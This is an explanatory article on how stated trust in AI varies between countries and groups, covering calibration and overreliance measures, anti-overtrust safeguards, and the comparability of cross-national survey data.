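# How trust in AI differs between populations, and whether safeguards against overtrust should differ too

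## What trust, reliance and calibration mean

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's willingness to depend on an AI system that could be wrong. Surveys find that it differs between countries, age groups and occupations, sometimes widely. People who trust a system more than its accuracy warrants act on its mistakes, and people who trust it too little lose the benefit of its correct answers. Designers and regulators have responded to excessive trust with safeguards such as warnings, confidence displays and forced pauses. Whether populations with different levels of trust should have the same safeguards depends on how reliable the surveys are, what people do with AI advice, how accurate the systems are for different users, and what the law allows.

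People trusted machines too much or too little before chatbots existed. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines, opens with examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

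### Trust and reliance

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Vulnerability is essential, since someone with nothing to lose has no need to trust. The definition also separates trust, which is a willingness to take a risk, from actually taking the risk, which may or may not follow.

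Mayer and his co-authors had colleagues and managers in mind, so their definition has to be extended somewhat to cover software. Philosophers still disagree about whether people can trust an AI system, rather than only rely on it, because trust between people often involves expecting goodwill, while reliance can rest on a record of regular behaviour alone. Irlenbusch (2026) notes this dispute but sets it aside in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments.

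People rely on an AI system when they accept its answer, follow it, or leave it unchecked. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, which is an attitude towards it. Trust shapes an intention, which leads to action if circumstances permit. Any of these steps can fail. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point to the opposite case, in which a person has little trust in a system but has to rely on it.

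Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing what people do. The most common questionnaire, the Trust in Automation Scale, has 12 items, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", which people rate from 1 to 7. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) tested the scale on two samples of 270 Americans, who read short descriptions of applications such as a self-driving car and a virtual assistant. Scores were higher for systems described as performing better or having more integrity. Statistical models that combined the scores with demographic and other measures explained more than 70% of the variation in people's stated intentions to use each system. That is a strong result for a questionnaire, but it covers only stated intentions, and no participant had to act on real AI advice.

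### What people bring, and what changes it

*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) builds on Hoff and Bashir's model, which divides trust in a system into three layers according to its source. Dispositional trust is a person's fairly stable tendency to trust, which varies with culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as the task and its risks. Learned trust comes from experience with the system. A pharmacist might generally like software, but trust a dosing tool less for an infant than for an adult, and trust it even less after catching an error.

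Baseline trust is the trust that a person or a population has before using a given system. Mayer and his co-authors similarly argued that, between people, a general propensity to trust matters before any information about the other party is available, and that it varies with cultural background. But trust in people is not a reliable guide to trust in AI. In the first of the two American samples, people's general tendency to trust other humans had no significant correlation with their trust in any of the three AI applications, while their tendency to trust machines did, at least when the description showed the system performing well.

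Baseline trust may also matter less over time. Lee and See report that, in research on relationships between people, predisposition to trust matters most when a situation is ambiguous and less as the relationship progresses. If trust in AI follows the same pattern, two populations that differ sharply on the first day may differ less after a year of use. Lee and See also caution that researchers may need to verify findings on trust in automation again when applying them to another culture.

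### Calibration in two numbers

Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and a system's capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. The same idea applies to behaviour, which is easier to count. Overreliance means accepting incorrect AI advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Two numbers therefore describe how well a person's reliance matches a system: the share of its correct answers that the person accepts, ideally 100%, and the share of its incorrect answers that the person accepts, ideally 0%.

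Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A trusting user accepts 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. A wary user accepts 60% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. A selective user accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 90) | Underreliance: right answers rejected | Overreliance: wrong answers accepted (of 10) | Total misjudged |
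|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 81 | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Wary | 54 | 36 | 2 | 38 |
| Selective | 81 | 9 | 2 | 11 |

The trusting user overrelies four times as often as the wary user but misjudges fewer than half as many answers, because with a system this accurate, most of the possible errors are rejections of correct answers. The selective user accepts 83 answers, compared with the wary user's 56, and lets through the same two mistakes. High trust is therefore not in itself overtrust. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, also distinguishes calibration, which is whether trust and reliance match what a system can do, from how high or low trust is in general.

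Which user does better depends on the system's accuracy. If only 50 of the 100 answers are right and both users keep the same habits, the trusting user misjudges 45 answers and the wary user 30. They misjudge the same number when the system is right two times in three. The stakes also matter, because rejecting a right answer may only take the time needed to do the work by hand, while accepting a wrong one can injure somebody. At 90% accuracy, the wary user does better if accepting a wrong answer does more than four and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

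For this reason, we should be cautious about inferring overtrust from a questionnaire. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) asked people in several world regions about facial recognition for policing and for payments, after showing them a short video about each. They recommend a moderate-to-high level of trust and treat the answer "I trust it completely" as a sign of possible overtrust. That answer is a sensible reason to look further, since no such system is infallible. But the respondents judged hypothetical uses, and a trust score cannot show overtrust without a measure of how well the system works.

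Some evidence suggests that trusting people can be better monitors. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which, when the machine's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. They suggest that high-trust people may adjust better to what a machine can and cannot do, but present this as an idea that merits investigation. One surprising result in one condition does not support a much stronger conclusion.

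### Difficulties in counting

No single overall acceptance rate marks the point where reliance becomes excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industry, lists three tests that researchers use. Reliance may be excessive if:

- people accept answers more often than the system is right;
- they accept wrong answers more often than right ones;
- they accept wrong answers, in cases they would have got right alone, more often than they accept right answers in cases they had got wrong.

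The trusting user in the example passes the first two. That user accepts 89 answers from a system that gets 90 right, which looks like nearly perfect calibration, and accepts right answers slightly more often than wrong ones. But the user also accepts eight of the ten wrong answers, so the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers need to be reported separately.

The last test on the list requires knowing what people would have answered without the AI, because a person who accepts a wrong answer may already have believed it. Most experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review therefore have participants answer first, then see the advice, then decide whether to change their answer. A stricter scoring method, which Raees and Papangelis trace to Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, counts only cases where the person and the AI started out disagreeing. It measures how often people correct a wrong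 first answer when the AI is right, and how often they keep a right first answer when the AI is wrong. If the trusting user had already given three of the eight wrong answers before seeing the advice, the simple method, which counts every accepted mistake, would give a count of eight cases of overreliance and the stricter one five. Ten of the 22 experiments use the simple method and ten the stricter one, so two studies that both report "overreliance" may have counted different things.

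Irlenbusch points out that people sometimes refuse AI advice on principle, for reasons of agency or dignity, and that it would be wrong to treat every refusal as irrational aversion. For example, a patient may know how accurate the software is and still want a human doctor to decide.

This scheme also assumes that the correct answer is known. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. By the usual measure this is appropriate reliance, because the hiker accepted a correct answer. But that measure leaves out what made the decision hard, including whether the hiker should have been looking for the shortest path. Benk and Sokol accept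 calibration for problems with known options and outcomes but object to its use as a general framework.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, identify a related difficulty with chatbots. A long reply may be only partly right, a user may accept some of its claims and reject others, and advice about a relationship has no agreed correct answer. They propose judging such uses by their results, such as whether the user reached their goal. The two acceptance rates work well for factual questions and for diagnoses that a later test can confirm, but badly for open-ended advice.

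### Measures and who gets them

A trust-countering measure is anything that a designer adds to a system, or that a rule requires, to reduce overreliance. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) sorts the available methods by how they work: some provide information, some make the user think, and some build skill. The main ones are these:

- A warning or disclaimer is a line of text about the system's capacity for error.
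- A confidence display shows how likely an answer is to be right, as a percentage or in a hedged phrase such as "I'm not sure".
- An explanation sets out grounds for the answer, which the user can check.
- A forced pause delays the answer, or the button that accepts it, to give the user time to think.
- An answer-first rule makes users commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's.
- Added friction, such as an extra click, slows the user at an important decision.
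- Training teaches people where a system tends to fail before they start to use it.

Safeguards against overtrust vary in their effects, and one that lowers trust indiscriminately can do harm. For example, a warning might cut acceptance of right and wrong answers alike by 20 percentage points. If the system is 90% accurate, the warning prevents two cases of overreliance per 100 answers and creates eighteen of underreliance, whether the user is trusting or wary. A useful safeguard has to lower acceptance of wrong answers while leaving acceptance of right ones mostly intact.

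Designers can apply any of these measures in three ways. A uniform setting applies the measure at the same strength for every user. A group setting varies the strength by a category such as country, age or occupation, so users in a high-trust country might get a longer pause than users elsewhere. An individual setting varies the strength according to how each person has been using the AI.

*CRiDiT* (2026), an experimental testbed, illustrates the individual approach. At each point in a session, the software estimates the person's trust (*H*) and the system's trustworthiness (*M*), then computes the gap Δ = *H* − *M*. If Δ rises above a threshold τ, the software classifies the person as overtrusting, displays a warning and sends an additional prompt to the language model. If Δ falls below −τ, it classifies the person as undertrusting and uses a different warning and prompt. A lower τ makes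 the software respond to smaller gaps, which suits riskier uses. The approach depends on accurate estimates, since an error in *H* can cause the software to warn the wrong person.

An individual setting also depends on observed behaviour, and a new user has not yet supplied any. Goroza and colleagues suggest using personal factors to set the starting point, then adjusting it according to demonstrated reliance. Behaviour may deserve the larger role, because in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), each person's rate of overreliance stayed stable through the experiment, while personality measures barely predicted it.

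The argument for varying a safeguard between populations is that its benefit depends on how much people already trust the AI. Suppose a forced pause before each of the 100 answers halves the acceptance of wrong answers and doesn't affect the acceptance of right ones. The trusting user then accepts four fewer wrong answers and the wary user one fewer, though both sit through 100 pauses. The pause doesn't help with the wary user's larger problem, which is rejecting 36 right answers.

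## How stated trust in AI differs between countries

Three recent surveys are large enough to show how widely stated trust in AI varies between countries. For its *AI Monitor 2026*, the polling company Ipsos questioned 23,532 adults in 32 countries in March and April 2026. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) at the University of Melbourne surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They worked independently, though the consulting firm KPMG paid for part of the research.

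Another polling company, Gallup, is working with Microsoft on a survey that will eventually cover more than 140 countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) presented the first results, from 37 countries, in September 2026. According to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026), Gallup questioned about 1,000 people in each country between April and July, and the results do not yet include India or Australia. *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом* (Antipov, 2026) gives many of the country figures.

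| Survey | Question or statement | Overall | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | "I trust AI tools, so I don't check their work" (agree) | 31% | India 63%, China 52% | United States 23%, Germany and Canada 15% |
| Ipsos | "I don't always trust AI tools, but I use them anyway" (agree) | 63% | China 79% | United States 49% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | "How willing are you to trust" a given kind of AI (at least somewhat willing) | 46% | Nigeria 79% | Finland and Japan, 25–28% |
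| Gallup, in Antipov | Trust in the accuracy of information from AI (strong trust) | 36% (median) | Over half in Israel, Vietnam, China and Nigeria | Half or less in the other 33 countries |

The overall figures are not comparable. For example, Gillespie and colleagues count people who are only "somewhat willing" to trust AI, while Gallup's 36% includes only those who trust it strongly.

### Not checking, and using AI without trusting it

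The Ipsos statement about not checking comes closest to describing reliance, although it is still a self-report. It also combines two claims, so people who trust AI but check its work out of habit have to disagree, as do people who skip the check only for lack of time. Even so, Indian respondents agreed about four times as often as Germans and Canadians.

Using AI without always trusting it is twice as common, and people who do so can still trust it too much. In China, 52% agreed with the statement about not checking and 79% with the one about using AI without always trusting it. If the same people answered both, at least 31% agreed with both. They may have had different tasks in mind, such as following a recipe without checking it but checking a contract. Some may tend to agree with survey statements, a habit that varies between countries.

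In the United States the two figures add up to only 72%, so at least 28% of respondents agreed with neither statement. Some of them probably don't use AI. Ipsos' earlier *People don’t trust AI tools, but use them anyway* covers only Americans who do. Two in three said they don't trust AI tools but use them anyway, and 29% said they don't check the AI's work because they trust it. Both figures are higher than those for American adults in 2026. A country with many non-users can therefore look warier than its users are, although a warning or a forced pause would affect only the users.

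### Emerging and advanced economies

Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of people in the 17 countries that the International Monetary Fund classifies as emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies.

Gillespie and colleagues collected the answers online from about 1,000 people per country and matched most national samples to the population by age, gender and region. Everyone read a definition of AI and was then randomly assigned questions about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. The researchers defined trust as willingness to rely on a system's output and to share information with it.

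Willingness to trust AI also varies widely within each group of countries. More than 60% of people were willing to trust AI in Nigeria, India, Egypt, China, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but only 41% were in Poland, which is also an emerging economy. Emerging economies differed by up to 38 points, about twice the 18-point gap between the averages of the two groups. Among advanced economies, Norway, Spain, Israel and Singapore all had majorities willing to trust AI. When Gillespie and colleagues considered use, acceptance and general attitudes as well as trust, the advanced economies that stood out were Norway, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Latvia. A rule that set stronger safeguards for emerging economies would apply to Poland but not to Norway, even though a larger share of people in Norway were willing to trust AI.

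The gap remained after Gillespie and colleagues controlled for age and education, so it does not come from emerging economies having younger or differently educated respondents. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), a 37-country Pew Research Center survey, similarly reports that concern about AI is especially widespread in high-income countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes North America and Europe as more sceptical and Southeast Asia as the most optimistic region, but it draws on surveys by Ipsos, Pew and the Melbourne team, so it is not independent confirmation of their findings.

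### The country order depends on the question

People can trust AI to be useful without trusting it to be safe. Across the 47 countries, 65% of respondents agreed that AI systems have the technical ability to give accurate and helpful output, while 52% agreed that they are safe and ethical to use. The gap appears in both low-trust and high-trust countries. In Finland, half of respondents thought AI systems provide a helpful service, and a third thought they were safe and secure. In Egypt, the figures were 83% and 72%.

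Believing that AI is trustworthy is also different from being willing to trust it. Gillespie and colleagues measured both, and some countries rank very differently on the two measures:

| Country | Rank for seeing AI as trustworthy (of 47) | Rank for willingness to trust AI (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1 | 1 |
| Norway | 17 | 10 |
| Lithuania | 19 | 40 |
| Israel | 31 | 15 |
| Japan | 33 | 46 |
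| United States | 36 | 27 |
| Finland | 47 | 47 |

With about 1,000 respondents per country, each percentage has a sampling error of roughly three points either way, so a difference of a few places between the two rankings means little. Israel's difference of 16 places and Lithuania's of 21 are harder to dismiss as sampling error. Lee and See's account allows that an Israeli respondent might doubt AI but still be willing to act on its output, while a Lithuanian might think well of AI but be reluctant to act on it. A company that planned longer pauses for high-trust countries would include Israel if it measured trust by willingness, but not if it measured trust by belief.

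Trust also depends on what AI is used for. Among respondents who answered about healthcare, 52% were willing to trust AI, compared with 45% for AI in general, 44% for generative AI and 42% for hiring and promotion. Healthcare ranked first in 42 of the 47 countries, although the level of trust differed between countries. Gillespie and colleagues attribute the higher trust in healthcare AI to the direct benefit of better diagnosis and to high trust in medical professionals. Respondents read a description of doctors using AI to inform their decisions, so part of the 52% may be trust in doctors, and the result does not show that people would trust a chatbot's diagnosis at home.

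Trust in the companies behind AI is more closely tied to national wealth. People in emerging economies had high confidence in technology companies to develop and use AI in the public interest, and people in advanced economies had less. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covers 25 countries, found that more people trust their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trust the United States or China. Pew asked again about trust in the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI in its 2026 survey. Answers about companies and regulators don't show whether people believe what a chatbot tells them.

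Gallup's trust question is narrower, which makes it more useful for studying overreliance. In *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), Diego-Rosell says it covers only whether people trust AI to provide accurate information, not whether they think it is safe, fair or protective of privacy. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 25 of the 37 countries, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. But in only four countries did most respondents strongly trust its accuracy.

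Egypt's results differ widely between surveys. It ranks third of 47 countries for willingness to trust AI in the Melbourne data. But in Gallup's data, it is not among the four countries where most people strongly trust AI's accuracy. It is also one of only three countries, with the United States and Palestine, where negative feelings about AI were more common than positive ones. Part of the reason may be that the Melbourne team reached only people who answer surveys online. Gallup also surveyed populations that have had little contact with AI, such as Malawi's, where only 12% of adults had heard of AI tools. Lau and Nugroho point out in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question that is clear in one country may confuse people in another.

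Worry about AI is a poor measure of distrust. According to Antipov, 68% of Americans who use AI every day worry about it and 45% strongly trust the accuracy of its information, so at least 13% of them do both. Pew's headline finding that more people expect AI to cause job losses than job growth is also a poor measure of distrust, since someone may expect AI to replace workers because they think it works well.

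### Change since 2022

Trust fell in most of the countries that the Melbourne team surveyed twice. The team asked some of the same questions in 17 countries in late 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and again in late 2024. The share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%, with declines in 12 countries. The share who saw AI systems as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%, with declines in 13.

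Some of the declines were large, in both rich and emerging economies. Willingness to rely on AI fell from 43% to 21% in Japan and from 67% to 53% in Brazil. The share who saw AI as trustworthy fell from 68% to 52% in Israel and from 76% to 62% in South Africa. Different people answered each time, so the figures don't show whether individuals changed their minds. The drop in Japan took about two years, which suggests that a safeguard matched to a country's level of trust could soon be out of date.

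Gillespie and colleagues suggest that, as people used AI more, they learned about its limitations and became more careful. This is plausible, because the share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71% over the same period. But in the 2024 data, people who used AI more also trusted it more (the correlation was 0.48). If use generally built trust, a large rise in use should have raised average trust, but average trust fell. People who already trust AI may be more likely to use it. People may also have had different systems in mind when asked about "AI" before and after ChatGPT.

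It is unclear whether the decline has continued. Pew found growing concern about AI in some countries in 2026, but people can be concerned about AI and still trust its answers, and Gallup began its global measurements only that year. The surveys also do not show whether the decline brought trust closer to the systems' actual reliability, because they did not test the systems.

### Economic explanations

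Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI seems more valuable where it fills gaps in services, such as in places with few doctors. Some of their results fit this explanation. In emerging economies, 82% of people had experienced or observed benefits from AI, compared with 65% in advanced economies, and people who expected or reported benefits tended to trust AI more. But the largest differences in reported benefits were in fairness (66% in emerging economies and 43% in advanced ones), creativity (80% and 59%) and outcomes for people (84% and 64%). A shortage of doctors could help explain better outcomes, but not greater creativity. People who think well of AI may also answer every question about it favourably, so the link between benefits and trust doesn't show which came first.

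The same researchers point to the growing role of new technology in the development of emerging economies. That might explain why people there are hopeful about AI in general, but it explains less well why people in Norway are more willing to trust AI than people in Argentina, Chile or Colombia.

Greater experience with AI is another possible explanation for higher trust in emerging economies. In the Melbourne survey, people in these economies were more likely to have had some training in AI, and 80% used it at least every few months, compared with 58% in advanced economies. In Gallup's survey, however, an average of 29% of people in the seven wealthy Western countries used AI every day, compared with 17% in the other 30 countries. The two surveys cover different countries and measure use differently, but their conflicting results on which countries use AI more weaken this explanation.

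Differences in how often people use AI can explain only part of the gap in trust between the United States and other countries. Citing Gallup's American figures, Antipov reports that strong trust in AI's accuracy rises with use, from 8% of Americans who have never used AI to 15% of occasional users, 26% of weekly users and 45% of daily users. But even if every American trusted AI as much as the daily users do, the United States would still be behind China, Vietnam, Israel and Nigeria, where the figure is over half.

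People in poorer countries may also have heard less news about AI, including less of the bad news. Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant* cites Pew figures showing that roughly half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Gault notes that Americans have repeatedly heard from people inside AI companies that the technology could end all life on Earth. But awareness does not make people wary everywhere, so what people hear about AI may matter more than how much they hear. In Singapore, 96% of adults have heard of AI, and Begeek reports that 89% have positive feelings about it.

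### Cultural explanations

Gallup calls the combination of frequent use and high worry in rich Western countries the "Paradox of the Worried West". Worry was most common in the United States, at 74% of adults who had heard of AI, followed by the Netherlands (67%), Canada (64%), the United Kingdom (63%), New Zealand (61%), Ireland (60%) and Malta (57%). Diego-Rosell told Gault that worry about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon", but added that results for Germany and France were not yet available.

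The Melbourne data do not support such a strong claim. In Japan, 70% of people were worried about AI, and only Finland was less willing to trust it. In Spain and Norway, both Western countries, most people were willing to trust AI. The difference between Norway and Finland is especially hard to explain by broad cultural or economic factors, because both are wealthy Nordic countries, yet they are at opposite ends of the advanced economies in willingness to trust AI.

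Local circumstances may explain some of the exceptions. For Egypt and Palestine, Diego-Rosell suggests that people who already live with a lot of stress may bring some of it to their answers about AI, but says that the data cannot separate feelings about AI from feelings about everything else. A general national tendency to trust people is a less likely explanation, because trust in other humans did not predict trust in AI in the American sample described earlier. Regulation and confidence in government may also contribute, since they can differ between neighbours with similar cultures and incomes. In the Melbourne team's statistical model, confidence in institutions and safeguards was the factor most strongly associated with trust.

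## Whether survey answers from different countries can be compared

People in two countries can trust AI equally and still give different answers in a survey. One country's respondents may be better educated than its population as a whole, a question may have different connotations in different languages, or people may differ in how readily they agree with a statement, whatever it says. If these problems are worse in emerging economies, they may account for part of the gap in stated trust between emerging and advanced economies.

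### Who answers

Gillespie and colleagues recruited from online panels of people who had signed up to take surveys. They acknowledge that panel members in emerging economies tend to be more educated, urban, young and affluent than the general population. In India, 87% of their respondents had a university degree, as did 82% in Egypt and 78% in Nigeria, compared with 35% in Finland and 31% in Germany. The team also struggled to reach older people in eight countries, including China, where over-65s made up only 10% of the sample when they should have made up 17%.

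University graduates in the survey trusted AI more than other people did, so a sample with too many graduates overstates a country's trust. For example, if graduates were 15% of a country's adults, and 80% of them were willing to trust AI compared with 60% of everyone else, the true national figure would be 63%. A sample that was 87% graduates, like the Indian one, would give an estimate of 77%. This 14-point error is not much smaller than the 18-point gap between emerging and advanced economies.

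The real error is probably smaller, since the gap remained after the team controlled for education and age. Highly educated samples also did not always report high trust. In South Korea, 73% of respondents were graduates, nearly as many as in Nigeria, but average trust was 4.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.3 in Nigeria. Still, statistical controls cannot fully correct for an unrepresentative sample. Only about 130 of the Indian respondents had no degree, and all of them had joined an online panel, so they may be more comfortable with technology than most Indians without a degree.

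Interviewers can reach people whom online panels miss. For its 25-country survey, Pew Research Center interviewed people face to face in ten countries, including India, Nigeria and Brazil, and by phone in 13, including Japan, Germany and Sweden. The method therefore varied with national income, since Israel was the only rich country with face-to-face interviews. If people are more polite about technology in person than by phone, poorer countries will seem more trusting. The United Nations Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) also mixed methods, using mainly phone interviews but web surveys in Germany and the United States.

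### What people think "AI" means

Before its global survey, Gallup tested draft questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Lau and Nugroho report that participants generally took "AI" to mean chatbots, and that some South Africans called any AI "ChatGPT". An abstract definition of AI, as computers doing things that usually require human thinking, confused people more than it helped them. Gallup's final version lists common uses, such as writing text and answering questions, and names specific tools, with different examples in each country.

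Local examples make the question clearer, but people in different countries may then be judging different products. If the chatbot named in one country's questionnaire makes more mistakes than the one named in another's, people could give different answers even if they were equally trusting by nature. Gillespie and colleagues used a broader description, mentioning self-driving cars and credit card fraud detection as well as generated text. The difference in descriptions may be another reason why Egypt's results differ so much between the two surveys.

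Gallup also asks people whether they have heard of AI, and only those who have are asked about their use of it and attitudes toward it. This avoids collecting meaningless answers, but it means that nearly all adults in Singapore get the later questions and only a small minority in Malawi do. Malawians who have heard of AI are probably more urban and educated than other Malawians. The awareness question can therefore bring back some of the bias of an online panel, even if the full sample was representative.

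The answer options also affect whether responses can be compared. Participants objected to a draft question that made them choose whether AI made them feel more hopeful or more worried. One Indian woman said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup now asks about each feeling separately. It also split up the category of "daily" users, because people who used AI many times a day felt very differently about it from people who used it once a day. Without that distinction, a survey might compare one country's heavy users with another's light users.

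### The habit of agreeing

Some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, while others tend to choose the middle of the scale. Researchers call these habits response styles. If response styles differ between countries, answers to a statement such as "I trust AI" will make some countries look more trusting than they are.

Two questions in Ipsos' 2026 survey help show how much a general tendency to agree might affect answers. Ipsos asked people whether they trust AI not to discriminate against any group, and whether they trust other people not to. The tendency should raise both figures, so subtracting one from the other should remove much of its effect.

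| Country | Trust AI not to discriminate | Trust people not to discriminate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 80% | 81% | −1 |
| China | 80% | 69% | +11 |
| Brazil | 57% | 31% | +26 |
| Great Britain | 38% | 41% | −3 |
| Sweden | 33% | 24% | +9 |

India ties with China for the most trust in AI, but subtracting each country's trust in people puts India behind Brazil, China and Sweden. Indians were 47 points more likely than Swedes to trust AI to be fair, but 57 points more likely to trust people to be fair.

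India's earlier results also suggest that the subtraction removes something artificial. Ipsos (2025) found that 67% of Indians trusted AI not to discriminate and 66% trusted people not to. Over the next year, both figures rose by more than 12 points, while the difference between them hardly changed. A change in survey method seems a more plausible explanation than such a large real increase in trust in both AI and people. According to a technical note published by Agency Reporter, Ipsos used a separate platform for India in 2025, and its 2026 report gives no earlier Indian figures.

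Another possible sign of response style is agreement with statements that seem to conflict. In the 2025 survey, 58% of Thais said that AI products made them nervous and 79% said that the products made them excited, so at least 37% agreed with both statements. In Japan, the figures were 29% and 46%. But Gallup's interviews show that mixed feelings about AI can be sincere, so agreeing with both statements doesn't prove that someone agrees with everything.

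The main problem with the subtraction is that trust in other people really does differ between countries. If discrimination is more common in Brazil than in India, Brazilians have good reason to doubt that people will be fair. Subtracting their answer then treats an accurate opinion as a response style and exaggerates their trust in AI. The difference also cannot exceed 19 points in India, where 81% trust people not to discriminate, but could reach 69 in Brazil.

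The subtraction also changes the question to whether people trust AI more than they trust each other. That comparison is useful to an employer choosing between software and a manager to screen job applicants, but less useful for predicting whether someone will check a chatbot's answer.

A better remedy is to include statements worded in opposite directions, as the Trust in Automation Scale does, so that a person who agrees with everything scores near the middle. Gillespie and colleagues used attention checks and removed people who both failed one and gave the same response to question after question. This catches careless respondents, but not those who agree only slightly too readily.

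### Measurement invariance

When a survey measures trust with several questions, researchers can test whether the questions work in the same way in each country. If they do, the survey has measurement invariance. The usual test assumes that a person's answer to each question depends on their underlying trust:

answer = intercept + loading × trust + error

The intercept is the answer that the model predicts for someone whose trust is zero. The loading is how much the answer rises with each additional unit of trust. The error covers everything else, such as misreading the question. Each question has its own intercept and loading, and researchers check whether they match across countries at three levels:

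- Configural invariance means that the same questions group together in every country. It suggests that people have a similar concept in mind, but does not make their scores comparable.
- Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as whether trust rises more steeply with use in one country than in another.
- Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are equal too. Average scores then become comparable, because people with the same trust give the same answer, apart from error, wherever they live.

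Suppose people in two countries both have an underlying trust of 4, and a question has a loading of 0.8 in both. If the intercept is 1.0 in the first country and 1.7 in the second, the average answers will be 4.2 and 4.9. This false gap of 0.7 is as large as the gap between France (3.5) and Mexico (4.2) in the Melbourne data. Percentages can make it look even larger. If people have to answer in whole numbers, the typical person will choose 4 in the first country and 5 in the second, and a report that counts answers of 5 and above as "willing to trust" will include only the second person.

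Intercepts matter less for changes over time. If trust falls by one unit in both countries, the average answer falls by 0.8 in both, whatever the intercepts are.

The test finds questions that are out of line with the others, so it can miss a response style that affects every question. If people in one country add half a point to every answer, all the intercepts shift together, and the shift will probably look like higher trust. The test also can't check a single question, such as Ipsos' statement about not checking AI's work or Gallup's question about accuracy, because there is nothing to compare it with.

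Gillespie and colleagues measured trust with seven questions and report that all their scales were reliable. Reliability means that people who score high on one question tend to score high on the others. That can be true in every country even if the intercepts differ.

### Tests of scales about AI

Survey answers can fail the test even between fairly similar countries. In *Measurement invariance of the artificial intelligence attitude scale* (2025), Talik, Talik and Grassini compared how 511 Poles, 230 Britons and 300 Americans responded to four statements, such as "I believe that AI will improve my life". The statements formed a single scale in all three countries, but the loadings matched only after the researchers exempted the statement that AI is positive for humanity. Translation may partly explain this, since the Polish version of that statement also includes a phrase about bringing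 benefits to humanity.

The intercepts did not match. When Talik and colleagues required them to be equal, two measures of the model's fit worsened by more than the accepted limits: CFI by 0.025 (limit 0.010) and RMSEA by 0.06 (limit 0.015). Scores on the scale therefore cannot be used to tell whether Poles have a better opinion of AI than Britons or Americans. Differences in recruitment may partly explain the mismatch, because the British respondents came from the online research platform Prolific and the Polish ones from a survey company.

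*Assessing the Measurement Invariance of the Human–Computer Trust Scale* (2025) examines trust more directly. In Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Estonia and Mongolia, 586 people watched a two-minute video about facial recognition, then rated statements about its competence, benevolence and risks and the legal protections around it. The researchers dropped two of the 11 statements because they worked poorly in some countries. They then used a related method to test, for each pair of countries, whether the answers combined into scores in the same way.

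Only three of the ten pairs passed completely: Singapore and Brazil, Singapore and Estonia, and Mongolia and Malaysia. Among the other pairs, the trust measure failed most often. The samples were small (107 to 133 people per country) and came partly from the researchers' own contacts. Small samples make real differences harder to detect, so the three passes are weaker evidence than they seem.

These tests show that scores can be misleading, but not how much a ranking of countries might change. A larger study of trust in scientists gives some idea. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (Yang and Ma, 2026) reanalysed answers to 12 questions from 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions, and found metric invariance but not scalar invariance. It then used alignment, which estimates each country's average while allowing some intercepts and loadings to differ. Alignment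 worked for only two of the four aspects of trustworthiness in the questionnaire.

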